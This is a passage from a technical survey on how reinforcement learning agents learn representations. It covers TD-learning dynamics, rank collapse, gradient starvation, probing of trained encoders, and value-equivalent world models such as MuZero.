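Lyle and Rowland prove that the error of a single value function lines up with the leading eigenvector from almost any starting point, and that the errors of $K$ value functions together span the leading $K$. The proof assumes that $P$ has real eigenvectors and eigenvalues of distinct sizes. In every environment, the leading eigenvector has the same value in all states, so information about the layout comes from the next ones. For example, if two large halls are joined by a narrow door, the second eigenvector for a random walk is positive in one hall and negative in the other.

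Monte Carlo learning can also pick up the structure of the transitions. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compares the features that Monte Carlo and TD learning produce when an agent predicts returns for many reward signals at once. The Monte Carlo features capture the main directions of variation in the returns, which depend on the transitions as well as the rewards. If transitions are equally likely in both directions and the reward signals are orthogonal, the two methods learn the same features. For TD learning, the paper shows that subspaces other than the one spanned by the leading eigenvectors are unstable, under assumptions similar to Lyle and Rowland's. When three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, two-dimensional TD features keep rotating and don't converge.

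### From one head to many

Structure in a table of values need not carry over to an encoder. With zero reward, the feature update is

$$\Delta\Phi=-\alpha\,(I-\gamma P)\,\Phi\,w w^\top.$$

The factor $(I-\gamma P)$ contains the transition structure, but $ww^\top$ restricts its effect to the direction $w$. Lyle and Rowland remove this restriction by attaching many value heads to one encoder, each with its own random weights. The average of $ww^\top$ over many heads approaches the identity matrix, so the updates affect all directions equally. Each feature then evolves like a value table under TD learning, and together the features align with the leading eigenvectors.

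This theorem assumes infinitely many heads whose weights stay fixed during training, and the alignment result also assumes zero reward. Even then, the features shrink towards zero as their directions align. When Lyle and Rowland let the head weights train in a small four-room grid world, one feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector, as predicted, but later converged to a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue. The theorem is therefore unreliable for predicting which features end-to-end training finishes with.

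In *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, Tang and Munos (2023) drop the assumption of fixed heads. They prove that joint training steadily reduces a weighted value error if the environment is reversible, meaning that the agent moves between any two states equally often in both directions. In simulations of non-reversible environments, the error still tended to fall, though not at every step.

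They also study a head that learns fast enough to always fit the current features as well as it can. The remaining TD errors are then uncorrelated with every feature, so training can rotate the features but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them. This prevents the features from collapsing into one direction. The TD loss therefore does not inevitably shrink the features or make their rank collapse, because the outcome also depends on how fast the head learns relative to the encoder.

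An encoder can avoid collapse and still learn features that don't capture the environment. With one reward, it can output the value itself as its only feature and reach zero error with $w=1$. Tang and Munos prove that the features move towards the leading eigenvectors, but only when transitions are symmetric and there are many independent rewards. In simulations with 30 states and two features, eight random rewards were enough to bring the features close to these eigenvectors.

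Results from deep networks matched the theory only loosely. On 15 Atari games, adding random value predictions to a tuned DQN improved performance marginally. Training the heads faster usually hurt performance, apparently because the heads then removed most of the error before the encoder could learn from it.

### Features that fit the current values but not the next

An agent's policy improves during training, which changes the values the encoder has to support. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) is named after the sequence of value functions from the first policy to the optimal one.

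The game with locations A, B and C shows how features can fit one value function exactly and the next one badly. If the agent always chooses Press, then Press is worth 0 everywhere, because pressing never earns a reward. Go is worth 0.9 at A and 1 at C, but 0 at B, because going from B leads to C and the agent then presses forever. A single feature with the values 0.9, 0 and 1 at A, B and C fits all these values exactly.

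When the agent improves its policy and chooses Go at A and C, choosing Go at B becomes worth 0.9. But the feature is 0 at B, so a linear head without a constant term predicts 0 there whatever its weight. Further training of the encoder can correct this prediction, since the error at B is large and the head's weight is not zero. The old feature therefore only delays learning, unless the network has also become hard to change.

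Dabney and colleagues prove that features fitted only to the current value function carry almost no guarantee for later ones. They are at least as good as using the current Q-values themselves as features, and nothing better holds in general. If the features can instead approximate every value function along the path with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the final policy's loss in value is at most

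$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

or $180\varepsilon$ for $\gamma=0.9$. Like the bound for approximate abstractions, it is loose.

They then trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames and saved the network every 2 million. For each saved encoder, they measured how well a new linear head could fit the agent's value functions from up to 30 million frames earlier or later. They repeated this with four versions of the agent that had extra prediction tasks. Methods whose features fit future values better generally scored higher. Agents that also predicted the values of their own past policies did best, with about twice the baseline's mean and median scores. This correlation across five training methods does not prove that the better fit caused the higher scores.

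Early targets can also have a lasting effect on which features the encoder keeps. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, finds that deep agents tend to memorise and attributes this to the unstructured targets at the start of training, when much of what the network has to predict comes from its own near-random outputs.

### Loss of rank and loss of capacity

The rank of the feature matrix is the number of independent directions that the features span. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured an effective version of it that ignores negligible directions. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $\Phi$, which measure how much the features vary in each direction, the effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

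$$\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_d}\ge 0.99.$$

Singular values of 90, 9.5 and 0.5, for example, give an effective rank of 2.

An encoder with low-rank features can still distinguish every state, since a single feature can take a different value in each one. But a linear head on a single feature can only output multiples of it, so a new value function usually requires changes to the encoder.

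Kumar and colleagues trained Q-networks on fixed datasets of Atari play. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank of the networks' features dropped steeply, and eventually only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions were active. Performance usually dropped too. Taking more gradient steps on the same data made the collapse in rank worse. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns prevented the collapse, but restarting the network before each round of fitting did not.

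Kumar and colleagues argue that the collapse happens because each round of fitting slightly favours the strong directions, and the distortion carries over into the next round's targets. If each round preserves 99% of a strong component and 50% of a weak one, and the targets simply copy the old predictions, then after five rounds 95% of the strong component remains but only 3% of the weak one. Real targets also contain rewards and transitions, which can restore some of what is lost. Kumar and colleagues prove versions of this effect for kernel regression and for deep networks without nonlinearities, but not for the networks in which they saw the collapse.

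*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) re-examined the question on three sets of offline tasks. It found that bootstrapping alone does not explain the collapse and that other factors can confound the link between rank and performance. The first finding is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' experiment, because bootstrapping can be necessary for collapse in some settings without being sufficient for it.

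Lyle and colleagues tested more directly whether agents lose the capacity to learn new targets. They took checkpoints of DQN-type agents from different points in training and trained each one to match the outputs of a random network. In most games, later checkpoints did modestly worse. In a separate test with handwritten digits, small networks got steadily worse over 30 successive targets, while very large ones got better.

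Feature rank fell consistently only in the games with sparse reward, as expected from the two-room model. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's representation collapsed, and the agent learned the game only after its representation recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs sufficient feature rank to make progress, but that this rank does not guarantee progress. The evidence that it is needed is mostly a correlation across games and this one Pong run.

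### When collapse does harm

Newer work separates several problems that researchers had grouped together as plasticity loss, a declining ability to learn from new data or targets. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 training runs of two actor-critic algorithms on simulated robots. As a stress test, the runs used very wide critics without normalisation and up to 16 gradient updates per environment step.

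On HalfCheetah, a task in which a robot learns to run, the critics' rank collapsed and more than three quarters of their units became dormant (almost inactive). The agents still improved, and none of their critics diverged. Rapid growth in the size of the Q-values distinguished the failing runs on other tasks.

For a walking robot and a four-legged one, Bu and colleagues tested which early measurements predicted divergence. They scored each with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

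| Measured after 15,000 steps | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| growth of Q-values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| rank drop since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Rank fell at about the same time as the Q-values grew, so it predicted failure almost as well as they did, but its collapse on HalfCheetah shows that low rank alone does not always cause failure. Low rank may still have hurt performance there, since periodically resetting the critic gave a higher return on all six paired runs. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats diverging Q-values as one mechanism that can cause severe plasticity loss.

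Collapse can also be temporary. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked a baseline agent on a small version of the game Breakout. The baseline's rank started low but caught up with the proposed method's after about 40 million steps. The proposed method's performance lead was largest while the baseline's rank was low, which is consistent with collapse slowing the baseline but does not prove it.

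To recover from rank collapse, a network needs a path for the gradient. *Force without transmission* (2026) studied rank collapse outside reinforcement learning, in deep networks with weakened skip connections (shortcuts that carry signals past a layer). In a replication with ten collapsed networks, none recovered on its own, and no added loss restored the rank. Reopening the skip connections let about half of the networks tested recover within 50 updates.

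Rank is ambiguous even when it does change. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rank also rises because an agent has learned the task, so high rank can be a result of success. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains groups of drones, the baseline kept a higher rank than the proposed method but did not have a better policy. The paper attributes the higher rank to noise from dormant units.

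### One sufficient feature can suppress the others

A healthy network can also fail to learn a useful feature because another feature already serves the same purpose. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In its experiment, a network was trained to classify photographs altered so that all dogs were brighter and all cats darker. The network learned the brightness difference at the expense of features that would have helped it classify unaltered photographs.

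With a value loss, the larger of two equally informative features can contribute more to the prediction. Suppose half the states have a value of 1 and the other half −1, and two features both distinguish the halves. The first feature is ±1 and the second ±0.5. If the head's weights start at zero, each weight grows in proportion to its feature. Training ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, so the first feature contributes 0.8 of the prediction and the second only 0.2, though the second could have supplied all of it alone. If the encoder trains too, the first feature receives twice as much gradient as the second, which widens the gap. Once the prediction is exact, the gradients for the weights and the features are both zero.

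With the cross-entropy loss of a classifier, the gradient for an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes, $1-p$ starts at 0.5. If one feature alone raises $p$ to 0.98, $1-p$ falls to 0.02, which leaves little gradient to train other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that strengthening one feature reduces the trained network's response to a weaker one. The theorem covers two weakly coupled features, two classes and a network that behaves like a linear function of its weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) adds that the proof is about the final response and does not show that the gradients shrink during training.

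*Gradient Starvation* also demonstrates the effect in an ordinary small network. When a straight line could not separate the training points by class, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could separate them, the network used only one coordinate, and standard regularisation did not change this.

A policy loss has a similar factor, since the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the chosen action's score is $1-\pi(a\mid s)$. Once one cue makes the policy confident in an action, choosing that action gives little gradient for learning a second cue. This suggests that agents are also prone to gradient starvation, though the theorem doesn't cover noisy advantage estimates or a policy that changes its own training data. An entropy bonus, which rewards a more spread-out policy, also counteracts this confidence.

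A starved feature can still be present in the representation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either one reveals the class. Earlier experiments had found that the predictions depended entirely on the digit, but the paper finds that the strongest components of the trained networks' weights also responded to the photograph.

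More data can change which feature a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that networks move from a simple cue to a complex one once there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. Experiments on partly synthetic data in the paper support this prediction. If the simple cue predicts perfectly throughout training, the complex one adds no accuracy. For example, an agent that always finds the goal behind a green door gains little from learning what the goal itself looks like.

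## What do the encoders of trained agents contain?

An encoder trained on reward may keep much more information than its loss requires, or lose features it had at the start. Researchers test this by freezing a trained agent's encoder and measuring what its features contain.

The first measurements of what trained encoders contain, made between 2016 and 2020, used small networks that played Atari games or navigated scanned apartments. Researchers later probed stronger agents, altered features to see whether behaviour changed, and built tasks whose exact hidden state they knew.

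### Decoding from frozen Atari features

*Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016) trained an actor-critic agent, A3C, on six Atari games, then froze the features that feed its policy and value heads and trained new decoders on them. One decoder predicted whether the immediate reward was positive, zero or negative. Another was trained to locate a frame from a nearby moment that the experimenters had swapped into a sequence, which tests knowledge of the game's dynamics. A third inferred which actions the agent had taken between observations (inverse dynamics).

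The table gives each decoder's performance as a percentage of what the same task reached with end-to-end training:

| Task | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Dynamics | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Inverse dynamics | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

Shelhamer and colleagues conclude that the features may be narrowly tuned to the task that the reward defines. The decoders did even worse on data from a random policy. Yet the features were very good for playing. When the experimenters erased the policy and value outputs and retrained the agent, it recovered far faster than it had first learned.

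The percentages need to be compared with chance, since guessing finds the swapped frame 25% of the time. On data from random play, the end-to-end decoder for Qbert found it 92.8% of the time. A third of that is 31%, barely better than guessing. In Breakout, the frozen features beat end-to-end training, perhaps because both the game and the decoding task depend on following the ball.

The low scores for reward look odd for an agent trained on reward. But states with equal values can have different immediate rewards, like locations A and B in the game with the lamp. Some of these ratios also compare small numbers. On random-play data, even the end-to-end reward decoder had an F1 score of only 0.16 in BeamRider and 0.03 in Seaquest. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

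A more serious problem is that the probing experiment has no untrained encoder for comparison. A network trained end to end on the decoding task can adapt every layer to it, so any frozen encoder is at a disadvantage. A score of 60% could mean that reward training removed information or that it never made the information easy to decode.

### The untrained network as a baseline

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used annotated source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores variables such as the positions of objects, the score and the number of lives, which gave them exact labels for every frame. They mainly wanted to compare self-supervised losses, but in an appendix they also probed agents trained for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method.

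They trained a linear probe for each variable and averaged the F1 scores. These are the overall means and five of the games:

| Game | Agent's game score | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
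| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The "most common value" column shows the results of always guessing the most frequent value in the training data. The agents seem to have learned a fair amount about the state of the game compared with that baseline. But they did worse than a convolutional network with random weights in 20 games, tied with it in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis. An encoder trained with the correct labels reached 0.78.

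A random network is a strong baseline because random filters still respond to what is on the screen. When a large object moves, the activations change at its old and new positions, and a linear probe can learn to read its position from these changes. Small objects change fewer activations, and the untrained network scored only 0.13 for the positions of balls and missiles, compared with 0.47 for enemies and other large objects. A probe may therefore succeed on a trained agent because of the architecture rather than the training. To tell whether training added or removed information, one needs to know what a probe could read before training.

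More than half of the total gap comes from Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, where the agents found little or no reward and ended with a score of zero or less. Their mean F1 in these four games was 0.17, against 0.53 for the untrained network. In the other 18 games, which the agents learned to play, the gap was much smaller (0.29 against 0.35). This fits the earlier finding that sparse reward can degrade features.

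A linear probe may find little in a successful agent. The Pong agent had the maximum score of 21, but linear probing gave a mean F1 of 0.09. The agent's policy head was a single linear layer, so it needed features that indicate which way to move the paddle, and these need not encode the exact position of every object.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask for tests with other policies and models. Their probes were linear and read only the last layer before the heads, so a low score does not show that a variable is absent from the encoder. Echchahed and Castro describe a nearest-neighbour test that does not need a linear readout. It finds the observations with the most similar features and measures how much their true states differ.

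Other evidence suggests that reward training changes which parts of the input an encoder emphasizes but doesn't remove everything irrelevant. Stooke and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected an encoder's output in Breakout. An untrained encoder responded mostly to the bricks, while a fully trained agent's encoder responded mostly to the area near the ball. But in other examples, encoders trained on reward also responded to distractions such as the displayed score.

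Networks can learn to encode these variables linearly if the loss encourages it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used linear probes to recover object positions and scores from two models trained to simulate Breakout and Pong. These models differ from PPO agents in architecture as well as loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Value losses and policy losses organise features differently

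Halvagal and colleagues come closer to isolating it. They trained two networks on images of a maze modelled on one used to study mice, with six left-or-right choices before the goal. The networks had the same architecture up to their output heads. One learned with DQN, a value-based method, and the other with PPO, whose policy and value heads shared an encoder. Both learned to solve the maze.

The experimenters then compared the features of every pair of states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. DQN gave similar features to states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, such as mirror images, but not to states that merely share an optimal action, while PPO did the reverse.

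Pairs that were equivalent under the homomorphism and pairs that shared an optimal action overlap too little to explain this result. Only 2.4% of all pairs were equivalent, while 30% shared an optimal action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared an optimal action, so DQN inevitably showed some similarity by action. But only 5% of the pairs that shared an optimal action were equivalent, so PPO's grouping by action could not have come from the homomorphism.

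DQN also replays old experience, while PPO learns from its current policy. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the loss, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent on a smaller maze with SARSA, which learns values from its current policy. Its features resembled DQN's, which suggests that the loss is the main cause of the difference between DQN's and PPO's features.

PPO's shared encoder also receives gradients from the value loss, but PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, so the policy gradient apparently dominated. In both agents, the typical pattern appeared before performance peaked.

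DQN must still distinguish mirrored positions to act correctly, so their features can be highly similar without losing the information that separates them. The experiment shows how the loss arranges states in the feature space, but testing which variables the loss makes unreadable would require a probe.

The pattern was weaker in other environments. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both algorithms grouped states by action, but only DQN gave mirrored states more similar features than random pairs. In Pong, DQN gave mirrored screens slightly more similar features than random pairs, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers, most strongly at the policy head. Neither environment has a known exact reduction, so the comparisons used mirror images instead of the full set of equivalent states.

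Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether these differences affect transfer between games. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the heads and continued on another. The table shows the change in score compared with agents trained only on the second game, averaged over three random seeds:

| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | +0.8 | −0.4 |
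| Space Invaders | Breakout | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Breakout | Pong | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | −5.9 | −4.2 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | +0.9 | +1.1 |

DQN usually transferred better, but most of its gains were about the size of the variation between runs, and its one loss was larger than all the gains together. Halvagal and colleagues link this loss to the games' symmetry, which is left-right in Space Invaders and top-bottom in Pong. But Breakout is also left-right symmetric, and DQN gained when it moved from Breakout to Pong. They describe the link as a correlation and suggest testing it by training PPO with an added symmetry term in its loss function. When they extended training on the first game to 200 million steps, transfer was neutral or negative, which they suspect reflects a loss of plasticity.

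In their last experiment, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had to navigate a small maze from a description. Positions with the same best action had similar features in all six description formats. Equivalent positions were more similar than their depth in the maze could explain when the prompt drew the maze as a tree and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the maze's connections in order, but not in the other formats. The weights stayed the same throughout, so here the prompt determined which similarities appeared.

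### One encoder for many goals

The clearest evidence against strong narrowing comes from navigation. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train agents to find named objects in realistic 3D scans of rooms. They split the objects at random into two sets and trained some agents on each set. If an encoder keeps only what its task needs, encoders should differ more between agents trained on different sets than between agents trained on the same set.

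To compare two networks, they used a form of canonical correlation analysis. It finds matching directions in the two sets of features, measures the correlation $\rho_k$ along each, and gives more weight $\alpha_k$ to directions that account for more of the features:

$$D = 1-\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}.$$

This distance ignores differences that amount to a linear remixing of the features, such as the same features in a different order.

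Encoders trained on different objects differed no more than encoders trained on the same objects from different random seeds. The result held in four more environments and with a second architecture. With a frozen encoder from one set of objects, a new policy also learned the other set with less experience than training from scratch required. In a separate test, agents navigated to given coordinates in differently furnished versions of one apartment, and the choice of versions had no measurable effect on the encoder.

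The agent's design helps explain this. The target's name enters the network after the visual encoder, so an image of a kitchen gets the same features whether the agent is looking for the fridge or a chair. The encoder therefore has to supply the features the policy needs for every target in its set, much like an encoder with many value heads. Both sets of objects are also in the same rooms, and reaching any of them requires recognising walls and doorways.

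Wijmans and colleagues point out that their tasks are quite similar, so the result may not extend to tasks that need different visual information. The distance they use also doesn't measure how useful the features are, and its weighted average could hide a small but important difference. They kept the policy small, with about 80% of the trainable weights in the visual encoder, because with a larger policy the agent could do the task even if the encoder was random and frozen. Successful transfer alone would then have been weak evidence of what the encoder had learned.

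### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network predicts the outcome of the game and the moves that a search procedure prefers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network for human concepts, including material balance, king safety and piece mobility. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116.

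Researchers trained sparse linear probes at each layer and at many points during training. As controls, they probed the raw input and also tried to predict random numbers from the features. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the input, and many emerged at about the same point early in training. A second training run gave very similar results.

A network cannot add information about the position to what its input contains, but it can make the existing information easier to extract. Most of these concepts help to judge who is winning, so training an accurate value head favors an encoder that makes them easy to extract. The theory predicts that useful variables will be present, so finding these concepts does not show that useless ones survive. McGrath and colleagues also caution that their probes measure correlation, not whether the network uses a concept.

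Probing for named concepts can miss features that nobody has named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero without labels, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. So an encoder can lack some human concepts and still make distinctions that human players usually do not.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

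In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent, model-free agent that had learned the game from reward.

For each square, probes were trained to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Others did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes did far better on the agent's features than on the raw board, even when given only the 32 activations at one square. An untrained network would have been a stricter baseline than the raw board, because even random convolutions mix in information from neighbouring squares.

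Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route, and 200 more with two routes for a box. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probes' directions to its activations to make it plan the long one:

| Layer | Agent's route | Random direction | Box's route | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
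| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The percentages show how often the agent solved the level by the long route. These features are therefore used by the agent as well as readable, unlike the progress signal in the robot-arm model.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located such plans in individual channels of a similar agent. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the future paths of boxes or the agent, and 8 as mainly holding the locations of targets, boxes or the agent. They could not interpret 21.

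When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 path channels from carrying memory between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The weights between path channels also encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game's dynamics. They found similar channels and weights in four more training runs.

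Training on reward can favour features that describe dynamics when good decisions need them. This agent was not trained with a loss for predicting where the boxes would go, but its best next push depends on later pushes.

### When the agent needs a state but does not learn it

The opposite also happens. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses games built around finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. The agent chooses the next symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity game, for example, the full sequence must contain an even number of 1s.

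Because the machine is known, Allchin could compute the best possible success rate and probe for the true state at every step. When trained on correct labels, the same kind of recurrent network learned to track the state perfectly on the main tasks, so any failure on those tasks came from training rather than a lack of capacity.

A basic actor-critic method failed on parity, reaching 67% of the best possible success rate, no better than random play. The probe stayed at chance even with five times as much training. PPO did better but struggled with larger counters. On a three-state counter, the probe could read the state from the PPO agent almost as well as from an agent also trained on the true state. With 11 states, the probe beat guessing the most common state by only 31% as much for PPO as for that agent, and PPO reached 46% of the best possible success rate.

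Allchin then tested PPO on 153 new automata. The hardest were the 103 in which no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent must track the whole history. The probe scored less than halfway from the most-common-state baseline to perfect accuracy on 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. The classification did not change when Allchin merged states with the same optimal values and actions, so it did not depend on distinctions the agent could safely ignore under that rule.

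One possible cause is that randomness hides the effect of early actions. In the parity game, a single later random symbol makes an even and an odd count equally likely, whatever the agent chose before. The reward then carries no information about the earlier choice unless the agent's later actions depend on the state, which the agent has not yet learned to track.

Agents rarely did well when the probe could not read the state. The probe failed on 106 automata, and agents reached at least 85% of the optimal success rate on only two of them. The median was 48% of the optimum. Agents could also do poorly when the state was easy to read. In a game where the sequence had to end in 1000, for example, the agent reached only 41% of the optimum.

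### Why the results differ

None of these studies varies all three factors (task, loss and layer), so the size of each effect is unknown. But the studies differ in several ways that make their results compatible.

One difference between these studies is what they probed for. Anand and colleagues probed for every variable they could label, useful or not, whereas the chess and Sokoban studies mostly probed for things that help to choose a move. An encoder could do well on the second kind of test and badly on the first.

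Another is the range of demands on the encoder. An Atari agent maximises one score. The navigation encoder has to work for many targets without receiving the current one as input, and AlphaZero has to rank the legal moves in a vast range of positions. If the visual encoder in the navigation study also received the target's name, it could in principle discard information that target did not require, and the similarity between encoders might disappear.

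Probing results also depend on the layer. Shelhamer et al. and Anand et al. read the last layer before the heads, which has to keep only the information needed for the outputs. McGrath et al. probed all 20 blocks of a network whose skip connections carry earlier activations forward, and the Sokoban plans are in recurrent layers that preserve the layout of the board. A variable missing from the last layer may still be readable in an earlier one. The existing heads cannot use it there, but a new head attached to that earlier layer could.

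## What does a world model learn if it predicts only reward, value and policy?

The Sokoban agent learned part of its game's dynamics without a loss that trained it to do so. Other agents are trained to learn dynamics with a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action so that the agent can compare plans before acting. A world model can be trained to predict the next observation, but MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and the agent's own choice of action, so it can leave out anything those predictions don't require.

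The argument for not predicting observations is mostly about capacity. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, objects that models built to reconstruct the screen use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter. Suppose a small model can track either a billboard or a door, but not both. The billboard switches between two pictures in a long fixed pattern that looks like coin flips to a model that doesn't track it, and the door is open 90% of the time. Tracking the billboard reduces prediction error by 1 bit per step, while tracking the door reduces it by 0.47 bits. A model that learns to predict observations will therefore track the billboard, even if only the door affects reward.

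### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea precise. Planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman operator, which takes a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r+\gamma\, v(s')\mid s\big].$$

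A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it gives its own version of the operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

In the game with the lamp, suppose a model's only error is predicting that Press leaves the lamp unchanged. Its updates are correct for every function that ignores the lamp. The model stops being value equivalent when a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off is added to the set. For this function, pressing with the lamp off should give $0+0.9\times1=0.9$, but the model gives 0.

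Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the acceptable set. With known rewards, Grimm and colleagues show that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of transition models whose dimension (the number of quantities still free to vary) is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

The lamp game has two actions and seven states, including the end of the game. With the policies "always Go" and "always Press", one function gives a bound of 84. Seven independent functions give a bound of 0, so only the true model remains. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones rules out no further models.

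A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives each policy in the set its correct value function:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

Many different models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In a grid world of four rooms, one such model moved the agent diagonally, which is impossible in the environment, but its errors balanced out and every policy still had the right value. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

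They also prove that such a model can assign any dynamics to a feature that affects none of the values, and give the background of an image as an example. Whether a feature affects any of the values depends on which policies are in $\Pi$, since even the lamp can affect the value of a policy that reacts to it. The guarantee for planning also depends on $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ omits just one deterministic policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value and the planner may choose a worse policy.

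The capacity argument has some experimental support. Grimm and colleagues (2020) restricted the capacity of models for three small tasks and compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. Policies planned with the value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when capacity was tightly restricted. However, all the data came from random actions, which covered the alternatives evenly. MuZero instead learns from its own play, which becomes more selective as it improves.

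### MuZero's three networks and its loss

MuZero's encoder, the representation network $h$, turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and outputs a reward and the next hidden state, $(\hat r^k,z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k)$. The prediction network $f$ holds the policy and value heads, $(\hat p^k,\hat v^k)=f(z^k)$. To choose a move, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search, applying $g$ repeatedly to follow possible action sequences and using $f$ to evaluate the hidden states they reach.

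For training, the agent takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first moment and feeds the actions it actually took into $g$ for $K=5$ steps. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k},\hat r^k)+\ell^v(y_{t+k},\hat v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

| Term | What the model predicts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell^r$ | reward | the reward the agent received |
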